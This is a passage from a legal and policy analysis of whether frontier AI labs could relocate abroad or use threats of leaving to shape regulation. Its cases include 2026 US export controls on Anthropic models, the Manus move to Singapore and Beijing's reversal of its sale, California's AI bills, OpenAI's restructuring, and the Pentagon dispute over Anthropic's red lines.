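IEEPA also requires a threat that comes largely from outside the United States, and an American company's decision to move doesn't fit that description well. Woodruff notes that presidents have had wide latitude on this point. Trump lost a case over tariffs imposed under IEEPA, but Woodruff regards that case as different because tariffs are taxes. This distinction seems right, since the statute expressly mentions blocking transactions.

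### The tax cost of a foreign parent

Tax law doesn't forbid a company to leave, but it can make leaving very expensive. If Anthropic moved under a foreign parent and its shareholders kept at least 80 per cent of that parent, the parent would generally still count as American for tax purposes. That might not matter to a lab leaving over a red line, because it would still have a foreign legal seat and probably no large tax bill.

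A lab that also wanted to leave the American tax system would need to be foreign in substance, either by having at least a quarter of its group's staff, assets and income in the new country or by merging with a big enough foreign company. At a value of $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would need a partner worth about $440 billion to bring its own shareholders' stake in the merged company below 80 per cent, and some tax penalties would remain unless the partner was worth nearly $1.2 trillion.

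Shareholders might owe tax too. If Americans ended up owning more than half of a genuinely foreign parent company, they would generally have to pay capital gains tax when they exchanged their shares, even though they received no cash. An early employee with $10 million of shares that had cost almost nothing could owe nearly $2.4 million in federal tax.

A lab would also owe tax on moving its intellectual property abroad. Suppose it had deducted most of its development costs in earlier years and then sold its weights and other technology to a foreign company for $500 billion. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, the tax would be about $105 billion, less any reduction from past losses. Other ways of transferring the technology would spread the tax over many years. In the bargaining model, taxes like these raise the cost of moving, c, whereas export controls and IEEPA raise the probability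 of a block, p.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Such a letter tells a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, and it takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department often uses these letters to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or transferring them to any foreign person anywhere.

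The letter cited two legal grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second is a section of the export regulations that lets the department require a licence where an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That section fits the order badly because the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to impose a worldwide licence requirement.

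The order reached Anthropic's own staff through the rule on deemed exports. If a company in America releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Showing a controlled model's weights to an Indian engineer who works in San Francisco on a visa would therefore count as exporting them to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents. Rozenshtein, a law professor, pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A lasting control would also give foreign researchers a reason to work in another country.

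Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) noted that the company was now in an odd position, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted it in a dispute that began with its limits on military use.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and use it as a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said the government then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. By his account, the government's safety standard was stricter than Anthropic's.

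Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a different account. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without any trick. It thought the same standard, applied to every lab, would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by law. The statement does not mention moving abroad, so it does not support the claim that Anthropic urged AI firms to relocate.

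The government soon backed down. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards and releases for both models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the original order until 30 June, when a letter removed the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). S&P Global (2026) later called this a partial reversal, but the letter covers both models without exceptions.

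### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on a server and only the answer reaches Canada. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability crossing the border while the technology stays at home. In three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014), the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code behind it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill was still pending in June, and it would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

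The deemed-export rule was also hard to apply to ordinary users. It requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. A customer who chats with Fable sees even less of how it works than someone who has an ordinary program's object code.

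The department could answer that access still gives the technology away through distillation, in which a foreign company sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay considers the distillation argument weak, because the rules exclude object code even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like the source.

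Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might itself be an export. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to block every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest, a point the two sides disputed. The letter also named the models, not any kind of answer.

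Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to challenge the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that the model was protected informational material. Legion dropped the case once foreign users had access again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented the company. No court decided whether the order was lawful.

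A lab leaving the country would be in a weaker legal position than Anthropic was in June, when the dispute was mostly about whether answering a question is an export. Copying weights to a server in London is a much more ordinary export, and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for these rules. American technology also stays under the rules after it goes abroad, which is why the letter covered re-exports, meaning transfers from one foreign country to another. A lab that had already taken its weights to London could still get a letter requiring a licence to show them to its new British staff.

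The episode also showed how quickly the department can act. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments review licence applications but not necessarily these letters. He also said companies now knew that the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. A court might eventually find such an order unlawful, but a lab halfway through a move could be badly damaged by then.

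Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. An order against moving chips or weights abroad would not cut off any customers, so the government could probably keep it in place for much longer.

### Manus moves from Beijing to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025. Manus runs on Western companies' large language models and Butterfly Effect does not train its own, so it isn't a frontier lab and had no large data centres to move.

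Butterfly Effect had taken $75 million from Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, and the US Treasury had begun asking questions about the investment. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, reincorporated its parent there, closed its Chinese offices and laid off many of the remaining staff. Safety commitments played no visible part in the move. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, explains that it got around both American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad.

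Beijing reportedly approved the move (Semafor, *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong*, 2026). Other Chinese companies had done much the same. The fashion retailer Shein moved its headquarters to Singapore, and TikTok set up its international headquarters there. Fortune (2026) argues that the strategy worked for neither company.

In December 2025, less than six months after leaving China, Manus agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Meta promised that Manus would no longer have any Chinese ownership and would shut down its remaining operations in China. China's commerce ministry announced an investigation in January.

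### How Beijing reversed the sale

In March the Chinese authorities summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both were living in Singapore. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) takes this account from the Financial Times, which cited three unnamed sources.

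On 27 April the commission prohibited the foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal, in a published order one sentence long. It acted under security review rules for foreign investment that took effect in 2021. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *The Manus Decision* (2026), calls this the first publicly confirmed use of those rules to undo an international AI deal. The rules are about foreigners buying Chinese companies, but Manus's parent was legally Singaporean by then. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* listed jurisdiction as an open question.

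Whether the purchase was legal turned out to matter little. Meta said it had complied with the law but didn't fight the order. Semafor suggests Meta may not have wanted to risk the billions of dollars a year it earns from advertising in China. Beijing also had power over the two founders, and it could enforce its order against a Singaporean company without Singapore's help.

Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge*, thinks Beijing considered where engineers had developed the technology, who controlled it and where the talent came from, rather than the place of incorporation. If other home states reason this way, redomiciling will give a lab very little protection. Kam also warns that Singapore's neutrality does not protect it from pressure by either China or the United States. A host state with good laws may therefore still be unable to protect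 a lab.

Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems in June (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). In August, Manus warned some users that it would delete data created since Meta bought it. Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again under its founders.

On 8 October Butterfly Effect said it had raised more than $500 million. 凤凰网's *一天收到上千份简历，融资5亿美元，Manus北京大举招人* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the company's value at about $4 billion, roughly twice what Meta paid. The Chinese company Tencent had taken over Benchmark's shares and become the largest outside institutional investor. On the day of the announcement, Manus advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing. It is also preparing a product for the Chinese market. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) adds that the company has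 considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong stock market listing in 2027 or later. It is unclear whether the founders can travel freely.

Manus's annualised revenue had risen to about $500 million by June, from $100 million when Meta bought it, but much of what the company moved out of China is going back. Other companies have noticed. Semafor cites a report that Moonshot AI and StepFun, two Chinese AI developers, were considering dismantling their own offshore structures.

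### China's draft controls on AI technology

Beijing reversed the Manus sale and has since been writing rules to catch such cases earlier. The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* reports that new rules let officials review a foreign sale based on where the company's technology came from, wherever the company is registered.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but doesn't cover giving foreigners access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that companies have already made public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.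 The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and that this requirement lasts until the final list takes effect.

Unlike the American letter, the Chinese draft would allow remote access without a licence. A Chinese lab could serve customers in Singapore from computers in Beijing, but it would need a licence to install a restricted model on computers in Singapore. The draft would therefore make relocating harder than selling abroad. A similar American rule would restrict a departing lab without affecting the customers that the June order cut off.

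### What a departing lab would still have to find out

The Manus case suggests that a home state may care more about who controls a company's technology than where the company is based. Beijing apparently accepted the move to Singapore and intervened only when an American rival bought the company. Washington might likewise tolerate a lab moving its headquarters abroad but object if a foreign state fund tried to buy control of it. One case is weak evidence, though, and Manus was a small company that used other companies' models. The US government would probably see the departure of Anthropic or OpenAI as a serious loss, whoever owned the company.

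China also used a power that the American government mostly lacks. An American court can take away the passport of someone facing criminal charges, but officials can't simply summon an executive to a meeting and forbid them to leave the country. The government has more power over chips and banks, and would have to rely on that to stop a lab from leaving.

Anthropic is a frontier lab, but it stayed and negotiated. Manus left to find foreign investors and customers, not to protect a safety commitment. No court has decided whether the Berman Amendment covers model weights, or whether a president can treat an American lab's move to a friendly country as a foreign threat. In the bargaining model, the two cases make a high probability of a block more plausible, especially for a sudden move, but they don't show that the probability is close to 1.

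## Companies' threats to leave over AI regulation

Companies and their allies have warned California and the European Union that AI rules would drive labs away. California has no export controls, and the EU can't make an American company keep serving Europeans. In the best-known cases, the government wanted stricter limits than the lab did, so these cases are mostly evidence about threats from labs that want looser limits.

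| Case | Threat or warning | Rule at issue | Could the lab have gone? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2023 | Sam Altman said OpenAI might "cease operating" there | A "high risk" label for large models in the draft AI Act | Yes, by giving up the market | Altman retracted within two days, and the EU passed the Act |
| California, 2024 | Trade groups and OpenAI warned that companies or talent would leave | SB 1047, a safety-testing bill | Yes, but the bill would still have covered its Californian business | The governor vetoed the bill |
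| California, 2025 | No known threat from a frontier lab | SB 53, a transparency law | Yes, but the law does not depend on where a lab is based | The governor signed the bill |
| California, 2025 | OpenAI's leaders reportedly discussed moving the company | The state's review of OpenAI's restructuring | Only with a high risk of lawsuits | The attorney general approved, with safety conditions and a qualified promise to stay |
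| California, 2024 to 2026 | Elon Musk said SpaceX and X would move to Texas | A law about schools, unrelated to AI | Yes | Musk's AI lab later joined SpaceX but kept its researchers in Palo Alto |

### OpenAI and the draft EU AI Act

On 24 May 2023, while the European Parliament was working on the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the law but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Altman objected mainly to the draft's "high risk" category, which might have covered models like GPT-4 whatever people used them for. OpenAI would then have had to meet extra safety requirements. A week earlier, Altman had asked the US Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, so he did not oppose strict rules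 in general, at least in public.

Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, replied that legislators would not let American companies blackmail them, according to The Decoder (2023). On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI "of course" had no plans to leave. In The Decoder's view, the company had never intended to leave a market of more than 500 million customers to Google.

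OpenAI probably would not have left the EU permanently, but a temporary withdrawal was plausible. In spring 2023 it had blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's privacy regulator objected to how it handled personal data, and restored it after adding privacy notices and an age check. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, but kept its other products on sale there. Withholding one product costs a company much less than leaving the whole EU market.

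The final Act gave OpenAI some of what it wanted. It does not treat general-purpose models as high risk by default, and it gives their developers a separate set of duties. But two parliamentary committees had voted for separate rules on 11 May, before Altman spoke. He seems to have known that the text was changing. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* quotes him as having heard that the draft would "get pulled back". France, Germany and Italy pushed hardest to weaken the rules for these models, in November that year. France and Germany had young AI companies to protect, which probably mattered more to them than whether OpenAI stayed.

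### SB 1047 and the warnings of an exodus

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for serious dangers, be able to shut them down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year.

The technology trade group Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* warned that companies would leave the state, which would lose their tax revenue. It also predicted that developers would leave to avoid prosecution for perjury, because an early version of the bill required them to certify their models' safety under oath. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley who also opposed the bill, saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

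In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) quoted Lofgren approvingly and added that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. OpenAI did not say in the letter that it would leave. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, reported OpenAI's statement as a claim that companies would leave to avoid the bill's requirements, which is somewhat stronger than what OpenAI wrote. Predicting that other people will leave is a low-risk way to make a threat, because nobody can later accuse the company of bluffing.

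Wiener called this a "tired argument" and pointed out that the bill would apply to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. The bargaining model shows why this is a good reply. A lab that moves to Texas but keeps its Californian customers still works under California's standard, s, so the host's standard F is also s. The condition for staying becomes

|s − L| ≤ |s − L| + c/v,

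which holds however cheap the move is. Of Lofgren's two possibilities, incorporating elsewhere would not have helped a company escape the bill. Refusing to release models in California might have, but the company would have given up a market of about 39 million people.

Wiener's reply is weaker for a lab that trains a dangerous model in another state and never releases it in California. Constitutional limits on state laws that reach beyond the state's borders could also have been a problem. But OpenAI and its rivals were selling to Californians and had no obvious desire to stop.

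In the podcast episode *Nathan Calvin on California’s AI bill SB 1047*, Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, suggests that some opponents feared other states would copy it. If so, they can't have had much confidence that moving to another state would let companies avoid such rules. Calvin supported the bill, so his account is only weak evidence of what its opponents thought.

The labs disagreed about the bill. Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI the year before, supported it, although he had announced weeks earlier that two of his other companies would leave California. Anthropic had objected to an early version, partly because it would have let the attorney general sue a developer before any disaster had happened. Wiener then amended the bill, replacing the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and dropping a proposed new regulator. Anthropic told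 the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The amendments addressed the complaint about perjury, but Wiener was also responding to companies such as Anthropic that wanted changes and had not threatened to leave.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out models for their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California but did not mention the possibility that they would leave. Eight members of Congress had urged him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi had also opposed it. Talk of companies leaving may have influenced Newsom, but he had several other reasons, and no public evidence shows how much each one mattered.

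### SB 53 and the states that followed

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on AI regulation. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it, while big business and technology groups remained opposed. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

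SB 53 relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. It does not require the outside audits or shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required. The 2024 campaign against SB 1047 delayed regulation by a year and probably weakened it, though warnings about departures were only one part of that campaign.

New York and Illinois did not offer labs weaker rules than California's, which we would expect some states to do if they were racing to attract labs. Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* describes the three states' laws as the country's strongest on frontier AI. Illinois added the requirement for outside auditors that California had given up. Neither New York nor Illinois has a leading lab's headquarters, so neither had much to lose if labs disliked its law. A market-based rule lets such states regulate labs based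 elsewhere.

### Who has left California since

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters in California. Musk's is the only frontier lab that has arguably left, and AI regulation does not seem to have been the reason.

Musk announced in July 2024 that his rocket company, SpaceX, and his social network, X, would move to Texas. He blamed a new California law that stops schools from requiring staff to tell parents about a child's gender identity. Fortune's *Musk is moving SpaceX and X to Texas* (2024) noted that his car company, Tesla, had moved its headquarters there in 2021 but still had its engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. X also planned to keep its San Francisco staff in California, moving them to San Jose and Palo Alto, according to an internal email reported by Fortune (2024).

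SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas and made its Starbase site there its official headquarters, according to Digital Watch's *SpaceX headquarters officially moves to Texas city of Starbase*. In February 2026 it merged with xAI in a deal that valued the two at $1.25 trillion (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Massive Merger Has Big Texas Ripples* (2026)). In May Musk said xAI would cease to exist as a separate company (China Daily (2026)), and in October he renamed the business SpaceXSI (Chu (2026), *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The lab therefore has a Texas parent company, but Komo, a business information site, still lists Palo Alto as the lab's main research centre. The lab also rented more space there in early 2026.

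Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, made a similar move with Dynatomics, an AI start-up that is not a frontier lab. On 30 December 2025 he filed papers giving it an address in Keller, Texas. The Real Deal's *Larry Page plots Texas HQ for AI startup* (2026) reports that the company leased 73,000 square feet in Palo Alto at about the same time, and connects the filing with Page's efforts to reduce his taxes. Companies apparently find it much easier to move an address out of California than to do without the engineers who live there.

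### OpenAI's restructuring

During OpenAI's restructuring, its possible departure and its safety commitments became part of the same negotiation. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later raised money through a for-profit arm controlled by the nonprofit. In December 2024 it proposed turning that arm into an independent public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would keep some shares and run charitable programmes in health, education and science. Investors had made about $19 billion of funding conditional on a restructuring.

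The attorneys general of California and Delaware could both go to court to protect the charitable purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit. Labour unions, charities and former employees asked them to intervene. Meta, a competitor, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block OpenAI's restructuring plan, and Musk was already suing the company. In May 2025 OpenAI conceded the main point by agreeing that the nonprofit would stay in control, as Fortune (2025) reported.

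Four months later, in September, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives had discussed moving out of California if the state obstructed the restructuring. SFist, a San Francisco news site, described the move as a "last-ditch" option in its summary of the report, and added that a spokesperson denied the company was considering a move. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* gives a milder version of the denial, that there were no concrete plans, which would be accurate even if the discussions had taken place.

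Both attorneys general announced on 28 October that they would not object to a revised plan. Altman wrote the same day that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. This promise still reminded Bonta that OpenAI could leave, but a company relying on that threat would be unlikely to promise not to make it.

Leaving would also have been risky. California's charity law would still have applied, and Delaware's review would have continued wherever the headquarters was. Bonta might well have sued to stop charitable assets from leaving, and a lawsuit would have delayed the investors' money.

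California had reason to want OpenAI to stay. The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) opens by citing the company's thousands of jobs in the state and an economic benefit of over a billion dollars a year. SFist wrote that a departure would embarrass Newsom, who was preparing to run for president.

Delaware stood to lose a company charter but few jobs, yet its Department of Justice accepted the same plan on the same day as California, after securing its own safety terms. This suggests that OpenAI could have got California's approval without talking of leaving the state. But the two offices negotiated in parallel, and Delaware had its own reason to please a famous company, since it competes for charters. Chris Coons, one of Delaware's US senators, welcomed the deal for reinforcing the state's leading position in corporate governance (*Senator Coons statement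 on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025)).

### Who gained from the bargain

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions by OpenAI and compares the resulting structure with both OpenAI's original restructuring plan and its previous structure.

| | Old structure | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security |
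| Nonprofit's control | Full management control | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9 to 19 per cent, by press reports | 26 per cent, plus possible extra shares |

The result is much stricter than OpenAI's plan but looser than its previous structure, so whether safety gained depends on which of the two is the baseline. A company that opens negotiations with an extreme proposal can make large concessions and still end up less constrained than before.

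OpenAI and its investors got most of what they needed. The deal removed the cap on profits, secured the conditional funding and made a stock market listing easier. The nonprofit got shares worth about $130 billion but gave up its claim to profits above the old cap, which could have been worth far more than the shares if OpenAI succeeds.

The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's share value rises tenfold within 15 years, from about $500 billion to $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the nonprofit for speed, when its safety committee is supposed to be able to stop a release. It also notes that the two boards had the same members except for the committee's chair. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California. Critics say it’s full of* (2025) raised similar doubts about the nonprofit's independence.

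The attorneys general gained regular access to OpenAI. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI must pay for outside experts if his office needs help reviewing certain major changes, including a move out of California. The promise to stay is weaker than it sounds because it has an exception for the directors' duties and a short notice period.

It is unclear how much the possibility of departure contributed to any of this. The Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) describes a heavy lobbying campaign before the approval. Bonta was also pressing OpenAI about children's safety after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that in September he said he was "encouraged" by a recent talk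 with Altman. The memorandum has a clause on reducing risks to teenagers, so the dispute over children's safety probably influenced the terms.

OpenAI made its largest concession before anyone reported talk of leaving, and it accepted detailed safety terms afterwards. If the threat had any effect, it more likely helped OpenAI get permission to restructure than weakened the conditions.

### xAI's Nevada charter

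xAI tests whether a lab's legal seat affects its promises. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, committed to a positive effect on society and the environment. The Decoder explains that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of that commitment and a public report.

xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to state records. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly betraying its public mission. CNBC uncovered the records more than a year later, and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarised them.

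Nevada has a reputation for protecting managers, but xAI could probably have dropped its public benefit status in Delaware too. Since 2020, Delaware has let public benefit corporations give up that status by a simple majority of shareholders' votes, and Musk controlled xAI. OpenAI couldn't drop its mission so easily because it was a charity, and two attorneys general had the power to enforce charity law. The type of organisation and the existence of an outside enforcer seem to have mattered more than the state of incorporation. xAI's promise was also very general, so its loss is weak evidence of how a lab would treat a specific safety commitment.

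xAI's ties to Nevada and Texas do not exempt it from California's AI laws. SB 53 applies to developers above a computing threshold and imposes its full set of duties on those with enough revenue, including the revenue of affiliated companies. Joining SpaceX may therefore have brought xAI more firmly under the law. In December 2025 xAI sued to overturn another California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. xAI would have had little reason to sue if it could escape that law by relocating.

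### Threats that leave no record

These cases probably distort how often threatening to leave works. As in Clark and colleagues' game, a government may give way before any dispute begins. A legislator may drop a clause after a private conversation with a lab's lobbyist, and nobody outside will know. OpenAI's discussions about leaving California became public only because someone told a reporter.

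Labs also have easier ways to influence the law than relocating. Abiri recounts that in May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and that the ban's supporters argued state rules would make America lose the race with China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Such a ban would have freed every lab from SB 53 without any of them moving. In August 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI, and Meta created a fund of its own for California.

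OpenAI then proposed a ballot initiative on chatbots and children. In *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, state senator Steve Padilla, whose own law the initiative would have affected, complained that it would write existing protections into California's constitution and make them very hard to strengthen. A lab that planned to leave California would have little reason to spend money on amending the state's constitution. The initiative fits Hirschman's expectation that owners of capital with nowhere better to go will try to change policy at home.

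### Anthropic asks California for stricter rules

In September 2026 Newsom ordered a working group to recommend ways to strengthen California's AI safety laws, including whether to require that developers be able to switch off their models, an idea from the bill he had vetoed. Anthropic replied on 15 October with a letter asking for more government power over labs, including itself.

Under the proposal described in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026), independent evaluators would report dangers to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Outside auditors would work inside the leading labs, which would pay into a state-run fund so that no lab paid its own auditors directly. Large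 developers would also have to publish risk reports at least every six months. Anthropic agreed that labs should be able to shut their models down quickly, but thought a law that dealt only with shutdowns could give false comfort.

In 2024 Anthropic had objected to letting the attorney general sue before a disaster, but it now wanted the attorney general to be able to act before one, with a court's approval. One possible reason for the change is that models had become much more capable in the meantime.

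Anthropic also had commercial reasons to want such a law. A company that already spends heavily on safety loses less from a strict rule than its competitors do, as with the German carmakers that supported tighter exhaust limits. Politico made the letter public on 27 October, the day after Anthropic filed to sell shares, and a reputation for caution may appeal to some investors. A proposal also carries little risk until a legislature adopts it. Still, the court power could halt Anthropic's own research, which is a large risk to invite just for good publicity.

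OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations on 20 October, supporting shutdown controls and auditors inside labs but not court orders to block risky models. Two labs in the same city therefore wanted different limits, and neither is reported to have threatened to leave.

Rules that apply only to what a company sells have little effect on a model it never sells. A power to halt work inside a lab would fill that gap, but it would also make the lab's location more important, because a Californian court can enforce such an order much more easily if the lab's executives and researchers are in California. If California acted alone, a lab that feared such an order would have a stronger reason to move its researchers to Texas than SB 1047 or SB 53 ever gave it. Anthropic has circulated a similar draft federal bill, which would reduce that problem.

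## The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's red lines and the offers from abroad

In October 2026 Anthropic asked California for stricter limits than the state had. Earlier that year it had fought the US Department of Defense, which wanted looser limits than Anthropic did. The defense dispute is the closest real case to that of the strict lab in the bargaining model. People in Germany, Britain and Austria tried to attract Anthropic during it, so it also gives some evidence on whether a possible home abroad helps a lab keep a red line.

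### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users were already looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two red lines existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

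In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The reliability argument applies to current models, so Anthropic might drop that limit without any pressure once Claude improves. The surveillance argument would hold until Congress changed the law.

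Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

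Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic was the most dangerous of these measures. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) judged that such a ban would put out of business any company that relied on Amazon's cloud and Nvidia's chips. Dependence on American suppliers makes it hard for a lab to leave the country and gives the government a way to punish a lab that stays.

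### Two labels and two courts

Hegseth applied the label under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and the courts disagreed.

| | Procurement law of 2010 | Supply chain law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
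| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Effect | The court set the label aside | The label stays in force |

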